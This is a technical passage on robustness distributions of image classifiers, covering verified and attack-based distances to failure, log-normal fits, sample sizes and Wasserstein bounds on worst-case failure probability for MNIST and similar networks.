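Bosman and colleagues compared two conventionally trained MNIST networks, called net and relu_4_1024, on training images that each had classified correctly. At radius 0.012, net was robust on 100% of its images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At radius 0.04, the order reversed: net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%. If misclassified images are counted as failures, the figures for net and relu_4_1024 are about 99% and 86% at radius 0.012, and 49% and 61% at radius 0.04, so the order still reverses.

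These percentages come from fewer than 100 images per network. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, a follow-up by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, used 1,000 images and counted misclassified images as failures. At radius 0.012, it found 94.8% for net and 93.9% for relu_4_1024. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so the two networks may be equally robust at that radius. Kielhöfer and colleagues also treat the two networks' 5% quantiles as equal. At radius 0.04, the follow-up found 40.4% for net and 71.9% for relu_4_1024, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

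The curves may therefore not cross, but testing only at radius 0.012 would still have missed a difference of more than 30 points at radius 0.04.

### Log-normal and normal shapes

A distance has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm has a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Log-normal distributions have few values near zero and a long tail of large ones. If distances to failure were log-normal, two numbers would describe their whole distribution, and a small sample would be enough to estimate both.

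Bosman and colleagues checked whether the distances are log-normal with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves and rejects the fit if a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. The test did not reject a log-normal shape for 11 of their 12 conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks. They suggest the shape may be linked to the gradients of such networks, which also tend to be nearly log-normal, but leave the explanation open.

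The log-normal shape fits other networks less well. On test images, it failed for all four adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST networks and for five of the six convolutional ones. After PGD training, for example, the lower bounds for relu_4_1024 averaged 0.290, but at least one of the 77 test images had a bound of 0.007. That value is far below the average, whereas a log-normal distribution has its long tail towards large distances.

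The test could not be run on five convolutional traffic-sign networks and one CIFAR-10 network because some of their lower bounds were zero, and a log-normal variable is always positive. Several other CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks passed, some on very little data. The PGD-trained convolutional CIFAR-10 network passed with bounds for only 28 of its 53 correctly classified test images, and for nearly all of those 28, the verifier left a radius between the lower and upper bounds unresolved. Its result therefore describes the distribution of the bounds the verifier could prove, which may differ in shape from the distribution of the true distances.

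Liu and colleagues reported normal rather than log-normal distributions. They computed radii for 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 networks and wrote that 25 networks passed a test for normality, but 12 of the p-values in their table are below their threshold of 0.05, which leaves 22 passes. Nearly all the radii came from an incomplete verifier, so they are lower bounds on the distances to failure. On the one small network where they also computed exact radii, the incomplete verifier's nonzero radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. If that percentage varies from image to image, the lower bounds can be distributed differently from the distances. The exact radii on that network failed the normality test too.

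### Why passing the test is weak evidence

With 100 images, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects a fit only if the gap exceeds 13.6 percentage points somewhere on the curve. That threshold assumes the two parameters were known in advance. Fitting them to the same images makes the gap smaller, so the threshold should fall to about 9 points.

Normal and log-normal curves can easily be this close. The network relu_9_200 has lower bounds with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A normal and a log-normal distribution with these values never differ by more than about 10 percentage points, so a sample of 100 images will often be too small to distinguish them. But they differ greatly for the most fragile images. The normal curve puts about 5% of images below radius 0.01, roughly 500 times the log-normal curve's 0.01%. The normal curve also assigns 3% of images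 a negative distance, which is impossible.

The log-normal curve also has a problem near zero. It puts the chance of a distance below 0.005 at less than one in a million, yet the lowest bound among the network's 95 training images is 0.003. That image's true distance is below 0.005 unless a time-out widened its bracket. Fitting the curve to the logarithms instead would make small distances more likely, but the result would depend heavily on a few images.

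Rounding to the grid of tested radii makes the smallest distances even harder to study. On the grid that Bosman and colleagues used, a recorded bound of 0.001 can represent any distance from 0.001 to 0.003. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers more than two standard deviations of the curve for relu_9_200. Four of the 12 networks had a lowest training bound of exactly 0.001, the smallest value the grid allows.

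Samples of 400 images failed the log-normal test. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded data. Rounding could fully explain the failure for a network with very small distances. In their least robust network, for example, it can shift the curve by almost 7 points, about the gap the test tolerates with 400 images. For relu_9_200, rounding can shift the curve by only about 3 points, so a simpler explanation is that the larger sample revealed a real departure from the log-normal shape.

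### Training images, test images and other networks

The curves on training and test images did not differ detectably for any of the 12 networks. But with just under 100 images in each set, the statistical test would usually miss a difference of less than about 19 points. The average lower bound was smaller on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. These are not 12 independent results, because all the networks used nearly the same images, and the test images may have been slightly harder. With 1,000 images per set, Bosman and colleagues detected a difference for the network named net, but not for the other two they examined. Training images therefore give a reasonable first impression of the curve, but test images are safer when small differences matter.

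Networks with similar curves can also differ greatly in which images are fragile. Bosman and colleagues ranked images by their lower bounds on each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images over all pairs of networks. It was 0.82 on training images for two networks with similar architectures, but only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images for net and relu_4_1024.

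Distances measured on one network are therefore a poor substitute for distances on another. An image close to failure on `net` may be among the farthest from failure on `relu_4_1024`.

### Differences between classes and groups

The follow-up by Bosman and colleagues used 100 images of each digit and found that the curves for different digits differed significantly on the same network. The curves for 2 and 6, the digits they compared across networks, also differed between networks. Training and test curves differed significantly for seven of the 30 combinations of network and digit, where chance alone would produce one or two.

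The overall curve is an average of the class curves, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose 2% of inputs in one class and 10% in another have a failure within some radius. If the classes are equally common, the overall share is 6%, but if the more fragile class makes up 80% of inputs, it rises to 8.4%. A Wasserstein ball that forbids label changes does not cover this change in class proportions, because moving an input never changes its class.

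Nanda and colleagues compared curves for groups of people in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race, using networks that predicted a person's age group. On every network, photographs labelled Black and those of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust than the rest, while photographs labelled Asian and those of children up to 15 tended to be more robust. Photographs of people aged 15 to 25 or over 60 were more robust than the rest on some networks and less robust on others. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, some of the differences between groups were present after one pass through the training data.

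These comparisons use DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner distances and radii for smoothed versions of the networks. The two attacks agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 cases across several datasets. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove which groups are more robust, because a group with larger attack distances may have nearby failures that both attacks missed.

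### Differences between random seeds

Training usually starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of just 0.057 percentage points. They then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

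| l-infinity radius | Mean share proved safe | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The choice of images does not explain this spread. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 points and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. If each network's result on each image were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 5 points, so some of the differences between the Mars networks may be mostly noise.

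The MNIST result looks less extreme when measured along the radius. The average curve falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001, or 14% of the radius. The same networks would look much more alike at a radius where the curve is flatter.

The steepness of the fall is suspicious. Most images here stop being provable within a narrow range of radii, whereas on the networks of Bosman and colleagues, the most and least robust images differ by a factor of ten or more. Their convolutional MNIST networks also had average lower bounds above 0.12, far beyond 0.008. The fall may therefore show where the verifier started to run out of time. If so, the seeds changed how easy each network was to verify, but not necessarily its distances. Le and Cao don't report the share of time-outs, which would settle this.

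They also point out that their standard deviation exceeds the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. That is a good reason to train with several seeds, but in many of those papers the networks were trained specifically to be provably robust at the reported radius, and such networks may vary much less.

### How many inputs the lower tail needs

The inputs with the smallest distances use the least of a Wasserstein ball's budget when moved to failure, so the lower end of the curve matters most for a failure bound. It also has the fewest observations. In a random sample of 100 inputs, we expect only one below the 1% quantile.

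The smallest of n distances lies below the 1% quantile unless every sampled input lies above it. The probability that it lies below is therefore

$$1-0.99^n.$$

With 100 sampled inputs, the chance that the lowest distance is at or below the 1% quantile is only 63%. The chance reaches 95% at 299 inputs, the smallest sample whose lowest distance is a valid 95% lower limit for that quantile without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If verified lower bounds replace exact distances, the limit remains valid but may be much too low.

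Kielhöfer and colleagues give a formula for confidence limits on a quantile of the distances, but its lower limit appears to be one rank too high. For the 1% quantile and 100 inputs, the formula gives the smallest distance as the lower limit of a 95% interval. That distance is above the true quantile 37% of the time, when this should happen at most 2.5% of the time. The correct lower limit is zero, because 100 inputs are too few for even the smallest distance to serve as the limit.

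A useful two-sided estimate takes many more inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a 95% interval for the 1% quantile runs from the fourth-smallest distance to the eighteenth-smallest. Estimating a share of 1% to within a fifth of its value (0.8% to 1.2%) takes about 9,500 inputs, almost the entire MNIST test set. Bosman and colleagues needed nearly three CPU-hours per image on their small networks. At that rate, 299 images would take over 800 CPU-hours, and 9,500 would take about 27,000.

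If a verifier proves that 299 randomly chosen inputs are all safe at the same radius r, the 1% quantile of the distance to failure is at least r with 95% confidence. This takes one query per input, but r has to be chosen before looking at the results.

Assuming a log-normal shape also reduces the number of inputs needed. Kielhöfer and colleagues found on three MNIST networks that about 100 distances were enough to tell which of two networks had the larger 5% quantile. Without the assumption, they needed at least 200. Their log-normal intervals also agreed with the 5% quantiles they had estimated from 850 distances. The 1% quantile depends more on the assumed shape than the 5% quantile does. For relu_9_200, the 1% quantile is 0.020 under the log-normal curve described above and below zero under the normal curve. A failure bound that uses a fitted log-normal also depends on the assumed shape.

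### What unsolved inputs do to the curve

All these sample sizes assume that the verifier returns a distance, or at least a useful bound, for every input. If it settles nothing for a share u of the inputs and F<sub>s</sub> is the curve for the rest, the full curve satisfies only

$$(1-u)\,F_s(r)\ \le\ F(r)\ \le\ (1-u)\,F_s(r)+u.$$

On the PGD-trained, fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier solved 18 of 47 images and settled nothing for the other 29. Suppose two of the solved images have a failure within some radius. The curve for solved images then gives 11% at that radius, but the share among all 47 could be anywhere from 4% to 66%, because any number of the unsolved images could also have a failure within it. If more than 1% of the inputs are unsolved, the distances for those inputs could all be close to zero, so a larger sample with the same unsolved share cannot give a positive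 lower limit for the 1% quantile.

Leaving out unsolved images can bias the curve in either direction. Larger balls are harder to verify, so the missing images may be unusually robust, and the curve would then make the network look too fragile. But images with a failure nearby may also go unsolved because the relaxation is loose around them, and leaving those out would make the network look too robust.

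Each unsolved image that an attack breaks within radius r raises the lower bound on F(r), but only further proofs can reduce the upper bound.

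## From distances to the worst-case failure probability

The worst-case failure probability is the largest share of probability mass that any distribution in the Wasserstein ball puts in the failure region. If we know each test input's distance to failure, we can calculate this probability with only a sort and a running total. If we have only upper and lower bounds on those distances, the same calculation gives upper and lower bounds on the probability.

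### Moving the nearest inputs first

Take a sample of n inputs, each with mass 1/n, and a budget δ. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the mass that a rearrangement moves from input i into the failure region. Moving this mass uses at least d<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> of the budget, where d<sub>i</sub> is the input's distance to failure. Moving mass to a point outside the failure region would waste budget, so the worst case leaves all other mass in place. The worst-case failure probability V(δ) is therefore the solution of

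$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_iv_i\le\delta,\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac1n.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright recognise this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Every unit of mass moved into the failure region adds the same amount to the failure probability, so the best strategy is to move the inputs in order of distance, nearest first, until the budget runs out. If a plan moves mass from a far input while some remains on a nearer one, moving the nearer mass instead gives the same failure probability and uses less of the budget.

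Write d<sub>(1)</sub> ≤ d<sub>(2)</sub> ≤ … for the sorted distances, and let j be the largest number of inputs whose distances add up to at most nδ. If j = n, the budget covers every input and V(δ) = 1. Otherwise,

$$V(\delta)=\frac1n\left(j+\frac{n\delta-\sum_{i=1}^{j}d_{(i)}}{d_{(j+1)}}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of the next input's mass that the remaining budget can move. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* describes the distribution that attains this value. In it, the j inputs nearest to failure are at their closest failures, at most one input is split between its original position and its closest failure, and the rest do not move. Misclassified inputs are at distance zero, so V(0) is the clean error.

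As δ grows, V rises more and more slowly, because each further input is at least as far from failure as the one before. For a very small budget, only the nearest correctly classified input moves. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that V(δ) = e + δ/d<sub>min</sub> in this case, where e is the clean error and d<sub>min</sub> is that input's distance to failure. With 10,000 inputs and a d<sub>min</sub> of 0.01, the equality holds only for budgets up to 0.000001. For larger budgets the formula is still an upper bound, but usually a loose one, because it treats every correctly classified input as if it were as close to failure as the nearest one.

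A limit on the average change across inputs can allow many more failures than a limit of the same size on each input. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, contrast the usual uniform limit with threat models that let the size of the change differ between inputs. Suppose the distances to failure are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. If each input may move by at most 0.001, only 0.5% of the inputs can fail. If the inputs may move by 0.001 on average, 10% can fail, because the nearest tenth has an average distance of 0.01 and the other nine tenths need not move.

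### The dual form and the cut-off distance

A second formula gives the same answer without sorting. For any number t ≥ 0 and any plan within the budget,

$$\sum_i v_i\ \le\ \sum_i v_i+t\Big(\delta-\sum_i d_iv_i\Big)=\delta t+\sum_i v_i(1-td_i)\ \le\ \delta t+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,1-td_i).$$

The last expression does not depend on the plan, so every t gives a valid upper bound on V(δ). Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the best t gives V(δ) exactly:

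$$V(\delta)=\inf_{t\ge0}\big\{\delta t+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-t\,d)\big]\big\}.$$

The expectation is over the reference distribution, which may be continuous. The theorem requires the failure region to include its boundary. Counting ties as mistakes ensures this for a network with continuous scores.

We can think of t as the penalty for using one unit of budget. Moving a unit of mass into the failure region raises the failure probability by 1 and incurs a penalty of td, so it is worthwhile only if d is less than 1/t. At the best t, 1/t is therefore a cut-off distance, so inputs nearer to failure than 1/t move and those farther away stay.

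The cumulative curve F(r) is the share of inputs with a failure within radius r. For a continuous distribution of distances, Blanchet and Murthy show that V(δ) = F(r), where r is the radius at which moving all the mass within r of a failure uses exactly the budget δ. In the example of evenly spread distances, r is 0.02. In a finite sample, the budget can run out partway through the input at the cut-off, so only part of that input's mass moves.

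### Testing a target probability

Someone may only want to know whether the worst-case failure probability stays at or below a target ρ. For δ > 0 and ρ between 0 and 1, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann prove in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that

$$V(\delta)\le\rho\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{\rho n}d_{(i)}\ge\delta.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the minimum transport cost of moving a share ρ of the inputs into the failure region. If ρn is not a whole number, the sum includes only part of the last distance. For example, if ρn = 2.5, it includes the first two distances and half of the third. The test does not work at δ = 0. If 5% of the inputs are misclassified and the target is 1%, the sum is zero and the second inequality holds, although the failure probability is 5%.

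Dividing both sides by ρ gives the version of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who extend the result from samples to any reference distribution. The worst-case failure probability is at most ρ exactly when the smallest fraction ρ of the distances averages at least δ/ρ. In finance, this kind of average over the worst outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk. For a target ρ of 10% and a budget δ of 0.001, the tenth of the inputs nearest to failure must have an average distance of at least 0.01. The average over all inputs can be much larger than 0.01 even when the target is missed.

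Misclassified inputs must count as zero in these sums. If we used their distance to a different prediction, as DeepFool's robustness measure does, the sum could be too large and the test could pass even when V(δ) is above ρ. In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann analyse a more conservative variant of the test, which gives misclassified inputs negative distances and so lowers the sum. A classifier that passes this variant also passes the exact test, but one that fails it may still meet the target.

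### Why the bounds exchange sides

Let l<sub>i</sub> be the verified lower bound on an input's distance and u<sub>i</sub> the attack upper bound. Any plan that stays within budget when the distances are u<sub>i</sub> also does so with the true distances, which are no larger. Any plan that is affordable with the true distances is affordable with l<sub>i</sub>. Writing V<sub>u</sub> and V<sub>l</sub> for the results of the calculation with each set of bounds, we get

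$$V_u(\delta)\ \le\ V(\delta)\ \le\ V_l(\delta).$$

Lower bounds on distance give an upper bound on the worst-case failure probability, and upper bounds on distance give a lower bound on it. We have to sort the inputs separately for each bound, because the input with the smallest verified lower bound on distance may not have the smallest attack distance.

We can also construct a distribution that attains V<sub>u</sub> by placing the moved mass on the adversarial examples that the attacks found and leaving the rest on the original inputs. Anyone can check the result by running the classifier on those examples and averaging the distances.

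In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) base an attack on this idea. Their method searches for nearby misclassified inputs, refines them by bisection, and chooses how much mass to move to each one. Earlier methods moved each input's whole mass to a single attack point without optimising the allocation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the new method reduced accuracy more than competing methods did in most of the settings tested.

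Le and colleagues also explain why a worst-case loss is a poor substitute for the worst-case failure probability. They prove that the two always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is constant on correct answers and higher by a fixed amount on mistakes, apart from an offset for each label. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, does not have this form. With two labels, its value is 0.693 for a tie, slightly less for a barely correct answer, and almost zero for a confidently correct one. A classifier that ties on 99% of inputs and is confidently right on the rest therefore has an average loss of about 0.686, while one that is barely right on every input can have a higher average, nearly 0.693, although only the first classifier makes mistakes.

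The gap ratios limit how far apart V<sub>u</sub> and V<sub>l</sub> can be. Suppose every u<sub>i</sub> is at most g times l<sub>i</sub>. Multiplying all distances by g has the same effect as dividing the budget by g, so V<sub>u</sub>(δ) is at least V<sub>l</sub>(δ/g). Since V<sub>l</sub> rises more slowly as the budget grows, V<sub>l</sub>(δ/g) is at least V<sub>l</sub>(δ)/g. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore at most g times the lower bound. If some correctly classified input has a verified lower bound of zero, its gap ratio is infinite and there is no such limit.

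### Five inputs

For example, suppose there are five correctly classified inputs, each with a mass of 0.2, and a budget of 0.01. Moving an input uses an amount of the budget equal to 0.2 times its distance.

| Input | Verified lower bound | Cost at that distance | Attack upper bound | Cost at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
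| C | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.024 |

With the lower bounds, moving A and B into the failure region uses 0.006 of the 0.010 budget. The remaining 0.004 is enough to move half of C, so the mass in the failure region is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.50. With the upper bounds, moving A and B uses the whole budget, so the mass there is 0.40. The worst-case failure probability therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.50.

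The dual form gives the same numbers. With the lower-bound distances, the cut-off is C's distance, 0.04, so t = 25 and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.50. The partial-sum test agrees. Half of five inputs is 2.5, so the sum includes the two nearest inputs and half of C, and (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04)/5 = 0.01, which equals the budget. Equivalently, the nearest half of the inputs has an average distance of 0.02, which is 0.01/0.5.

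The two probabilities differ only by a factor of 1.25, although the largest gap ratio among the five inputs is 2. D has that ratio, but it stays in place on both sides, so the width of its bracket does not affect either probability at this budget.

### Where more verification helps

At a cut-off distance r, input i contributes max(0, 1 − l<sub>i</sub>/r)/n to the dual bound. This contribution is zero once a verifier proves the input safe at radius r, and proving it safe at a larger radius cannot reduce the contribution further. In the example, raising the lower bounds of D and E by any amount leaves the upper bound at 0.50.

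Raising the lower bound on the distance of either A or B by 0.01 reduces the upper bound on the worst-case failure probability from 0.50 to 0.45. Raising both reduces it to 0.40, which equals the lower bound on the probability, so the worst case is known exactly even though the bounds for C, D and E have not changed. If better attacks instead reduced the upper bounds on the distances of A and B to 0.01 and 0.02, the lower bound on the probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. Better attacks on C, D and E alone cannot raise it, because their true distances are at least 0.04 and the lower bound calculation already uses the whole budget on inputs within 0.03.

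An attack distance also limits how much a verifier can still achieve. For an input with l<sub>i</sub> below r, further verification can lower the dual bound at that r by at most

$$\frac{\min(u_i,r)-l_i}{n\,r}.$$

This is 0.05 for A and B, and zero for the other three. Verification time is therefore best spent on inputs that have a lower bound below the cut-off and a wide gap between their lower and upper bounds. An input on which the verifier has proved nothing has a lower bound of zero, so its whole mass counts towards the upper bound on the failure probability, however small the Wasserstein radius. Such an input is often the best one to work on if the verifier has any chance of proving a positive lower bound for it.

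We can choose a trial cut-off r and run the verifier once on each input to try to prove it safe at radius r. Only the inputs that the verifier cannot prove safe then need a search over smaller radii. This could save much of the time that a full binary search on every input would take. A poor choice of r makes the bound looser but still valid, because the dual form holds for every t. The best cut-off can change as the lower bounds improve, so it is worth recalculating along the way.

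### A bound from certified accuracy alone

Papers on certified training rarely publish a distance for every input, but they do publish the certified accuracy a at some radius ε. This is enough for an upper bound. We assume that the uncertified share, 1 − a, fails at no cost. Every certified input has a distance to failure of at least ε, so a budget of δ can move at most δ/ε of the certified mass. Therefore

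$$V(\delta)\ \le\ 1-a+\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}.$$

The dual form gives the same result if we set t = 1/ε and replace each uncertified input's contribution with its maximum, 1/n. Whether the bound is low enough to be useful depends on a and on how δ compares with ε.

For the five inputs at a radius of 0.04, the certified accuracy is 60% and the bound is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. This is higher than the 0.50 from the full list of lower bounds because it assumes that moving A and B uses none of the budget, when it takes at least 0.006. The bound is 0.70 at a radius of 0.02 and 0.80 at a radius of 0.05. When a paper reports certified accuracy for one network at several radii, we can calculate the bound at each radius and keep the lowest.

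Attacked accuracy gives a bound from the other side. If the attacked accuracy at radius ε is b, a share 1 − b of the inputs have a failure within ε. The clean error e is part of this share and costs nothing to move, while the rest costs at most ε per unit of mass. This gives

$$V(\delta)\ \ge\ \min\Big(1-b,\ e+\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

For the five inputs at a radius of 0.03, b is 60% and the lower bound is 0.33. Using the accuracy at a single radius for each bound therefore puts the worst-case failure probability between 0.33 and 0.65. Using the individual distances narrows that range to between 0.40 and 0.50.

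The argument for the upper bound also applies beyond classifiers. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) estimates regions that should contain the future path of a physical system. It first bounds the probability that a path can leave the region after a change of limited size, then extends the guarantee to distributions in a Wasserstein ball.

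### Conditions on the norm, the labels and the sample

We must measure the distances in the same norm as the budget, or convert them in a way that keeps the bounds valid. A verified l-infinity radius is also a lower bound on the l2 distance, but we have to divide a verified l2 radius by √m, where m is the number of coordinates, before using it with an l-infinity budget. Upper bounds from attacks need no conversion, because we can measure the adversarial example's distance from the input directly in the budget's norm.

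The true labels must also stay fixed. If changing an input's label added only a finite distance κ, a correctly classified input could become a mistake without moving. Its effective distance to failure would be the smaller of d<sub>i</sub> and κ, and the worst-case probability could be much higher.

Transport of order p requires the average p-th power of the distance to be at most δ<sup>p</sup>. The same formulas hold with every distance and the budget raised to the power p. As p goes to infinity, the problem becomes the usual one in which no input may move farther than δ.

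The bound also applies only to the classifier whose distances we measured, which for randomised smoothing is the smoothed classifier. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) obtains guarantees over a Wasserstein ball differently, by randomising the model's input within a set of transformations such as changes of colour or brightness. These guarantees likewise apply to the randomised model.

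The Wasserstein ball in these calculations is centred on the measured sample, not on the population it was drawn from. If sampling error puts the population at a Wasserstein distance η from the sample, a budget of δ around the sample covers shifts of only up to δ − η around the population.

The dual form offers another way to account for a finite sample. If we fix t before looking at the data, the dual bound contains an average of n numbers between 0 and 1. When the inputs are a random sample from the population, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of such averages, implies that with confidence 1 − α,

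$$V_{\text{pop}}(\delta)\ \le\ \delta t+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,1-t\,l_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where V<sub>pop</sub> is the worst-case failure probability for a ball centred on the population. At 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039 for 1,000 inputs and 0.012 for 10,000. For five inputs it is 0.55, which would raise the upper bound of 0.50 above 1.

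## When the failure bounds are vacuous and when they are informative

An upper bound on the worst-case failure probability is vacuous once it reaches 1. The budget at which this happens depends only on the average distance to failure. The bound can already be too high to be useful at much smaller budgets.

### The budget at which a bound becomes vacuous

For the classifier to fail on every input, each input has to move at least as far as its distance to failure. The cheapest way to arrange this uses a budget equal to the mean distance. Write D for that mean, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Then

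$$V(\delta)=1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\delta\ge D.$$

The certified bound is the upper bound we compute from verified lower bounds. By the same argument, it reaches 1 when the budget equals the mean verified lower bound. If the budget also reaches the mean attack distance, it is large enough to make every input fail at once, so the true worst case is 1 and no verifier can improve the bound. Between these two budgets, the certified bound is vacuous, but the true worst case may be below 1.

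The five inputs in the previous section have an average verified lower bound of 0.04 and an average attack distance of 0.064. At a budget of 0.04, the certified bound is therefore 1, while the attacks show only that the worst case is at least 0.80. At budgets of 0.064 or more, the worst case is certainly 1.

The mean distance to failure is a poor score for choosing between classifiers, because a few very robust inputs can raise it without protecting the fragile ones. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give another reason why maximising it is uncommon, citing a result by Fawzi and colleagues that links a lower probability of misclassification to a lower mean distance.

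### A floor under the worst case

One plan that always stays within budget moves the same fraction, δ/D, of every input's mass to its nearest failure. The share e that the classifier already gets wrong fails anyway. For budgets up to D, therefore,

$$V(\delta)\ \ge\ e+(1-e)\,\frac{\delta}{D}.$$

If m is the mean distance of the correctly classified inputs alone, then D = (1 − e)m and the floor is e + δ/m. The worst case equals the floor when all correctly classified inputs are equally far from failure, and is higher when their distances vary. Overestimating m lowers the floor, so the mean attack distance gives a valid floor. The mean verified lower bound does not, because it can underestimate m and make the floor too high.

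This rules out most claims of very rare failure. To keep the worst-case failure rate below one in a million, the clean error has to be below that too, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million test inputs with no mistakes. The Wasserstein budget also has to be less than a millionth of the mean distance to failure.

Image classifiers have a limit that no training method can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image is within an l-infinity distance of 0.5 of every other image, and the classifier can give it only one label. So with ten equally common classes, at least nine tenths of the inputs have a failure within 0.5. Moving a mass of 2δ from those inputs to the grey image uses at most δ of the Wasserstein budget, so V(δ) is at least 2δ for 2δ up to 0.9. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million therefore requires a budget of at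 most 0.0000005. Changing one image in 7,800 by a single brightness level (1/255) would use up that budget.

A grey image shows no digit or animal, so it counts as a failure partly because the label is held fixed. But a definition that didn't count it as a failure would need to specify which images should keep their original label.

### How loose distances raise the bound

Log-normal distances show simply how the worst case depends on the quality of the bounds. The figures here are illustrative, though a log-normal distribution fits the distances for several small MNIST networks reasonably well. Suppose there is no clean error and an input's distance is exp(μ + sZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and s, the log-spread, is the standard deviation of the log-distance. The mean distance is then D = exp(μ + s²/2).

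The worst case moves the inputs with the smallest Z first. Moving all those with Z ≤ z puts a share Φ(z) in the failure region, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The cost is the average of exp(μ + sZ) over those inputs, counting the rest as zero. Multiplying the normal density by exp(sZ) moves its centre from 0 to s, so this cost is DΦ(z − s). Setting it equal to δ and solving for z gives

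$$V(\delta)=\Phi\!\left(s+\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{D}\right)\right).$$

With s = 0.5 and a budget of a tenth of the mean distance, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the worst-case failure probability is Φ(−1.28 + 0.5) = Φ(−0.78), or 22%, compared with the floor of 10%. The inputs that move are those whose distance to failure is at most about 0.6 times the mean. Some of them can move six times the budget because the budget limits the average movement over all inputs, and the other 78% do not move.

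If every verified lower bound is k times too small, the certified bound is what the formula gives for a budget k times as large:

| Budget as a share of the mean distance | Exact distances | Lower bounds 2 times too small | 5 times too small | 10 times too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 12.6% | 22% |
| 10% | 22% | 37% | 69% | 100% |

Attack distances that are 4% too large barely change the failure bound, giving 21.1% instead of 21.7% at a budget of a tenth of the mean distance. Lower bounds that are ten times too small make the certified bound vacuous at that budget, but at a hundredth of that budget they still guarantee a failure probability of at most 3.4%. A bound with a large gap ratio can therefore still be informative if the budget is small enough.

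Even with exact distances, the worst-case failure probability is low only when the budget is very small. In this example, it is 50% when the budget is 31% of the mean distance, 10% when the budget is 3.7%, and 1% when the budget is 0.24%. For a worst case of one in a million, the budget must be less than a ten-millionth of the mean distance.

### Measured distances on MNIST networks

The 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues have average verified lower bounds between 0.027 and 0.068 on correctly classified test images. (A later table in the paper gives 0.031 and 0.073 for the networks at these two extremes.) Misclassified images have distance 0, so including them multiplies each average by the network's accuracy. The certified bounds then become vacuous at budgets between 0.020 and 0.066, or about 5 to 17 brightness levels. The verifier determined nearly all of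 these distances to within one step between tested radii, so the true worst-case failure probability reaches 1 at almost the same budgets.

Adversarial training raises the budget at which the certified failure bound becomes vacuous, but clean error offsets some of the gain. For relu_4_1024, the lower bound on distance to failure, averaged over correctly classified test images, is 0.223 after FGSM training and 0.290 after PGD training. The accuracies are 97.8% and 78.2%, so the certified bounds become vacuous at nearly the same budget, 0.218 and 0.227. At small budgets, the FGSM network can have a much lower worst-case failure rate, because that rate is always at least the clean error, which is about 2% for the FGSM network and 22% for the PGD network.

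For some of the networks, the paper also gives the standard deviation of the lower bounds on training images. Under a log-normal shape, the log-spread is

$$s=\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2\big)}.$$

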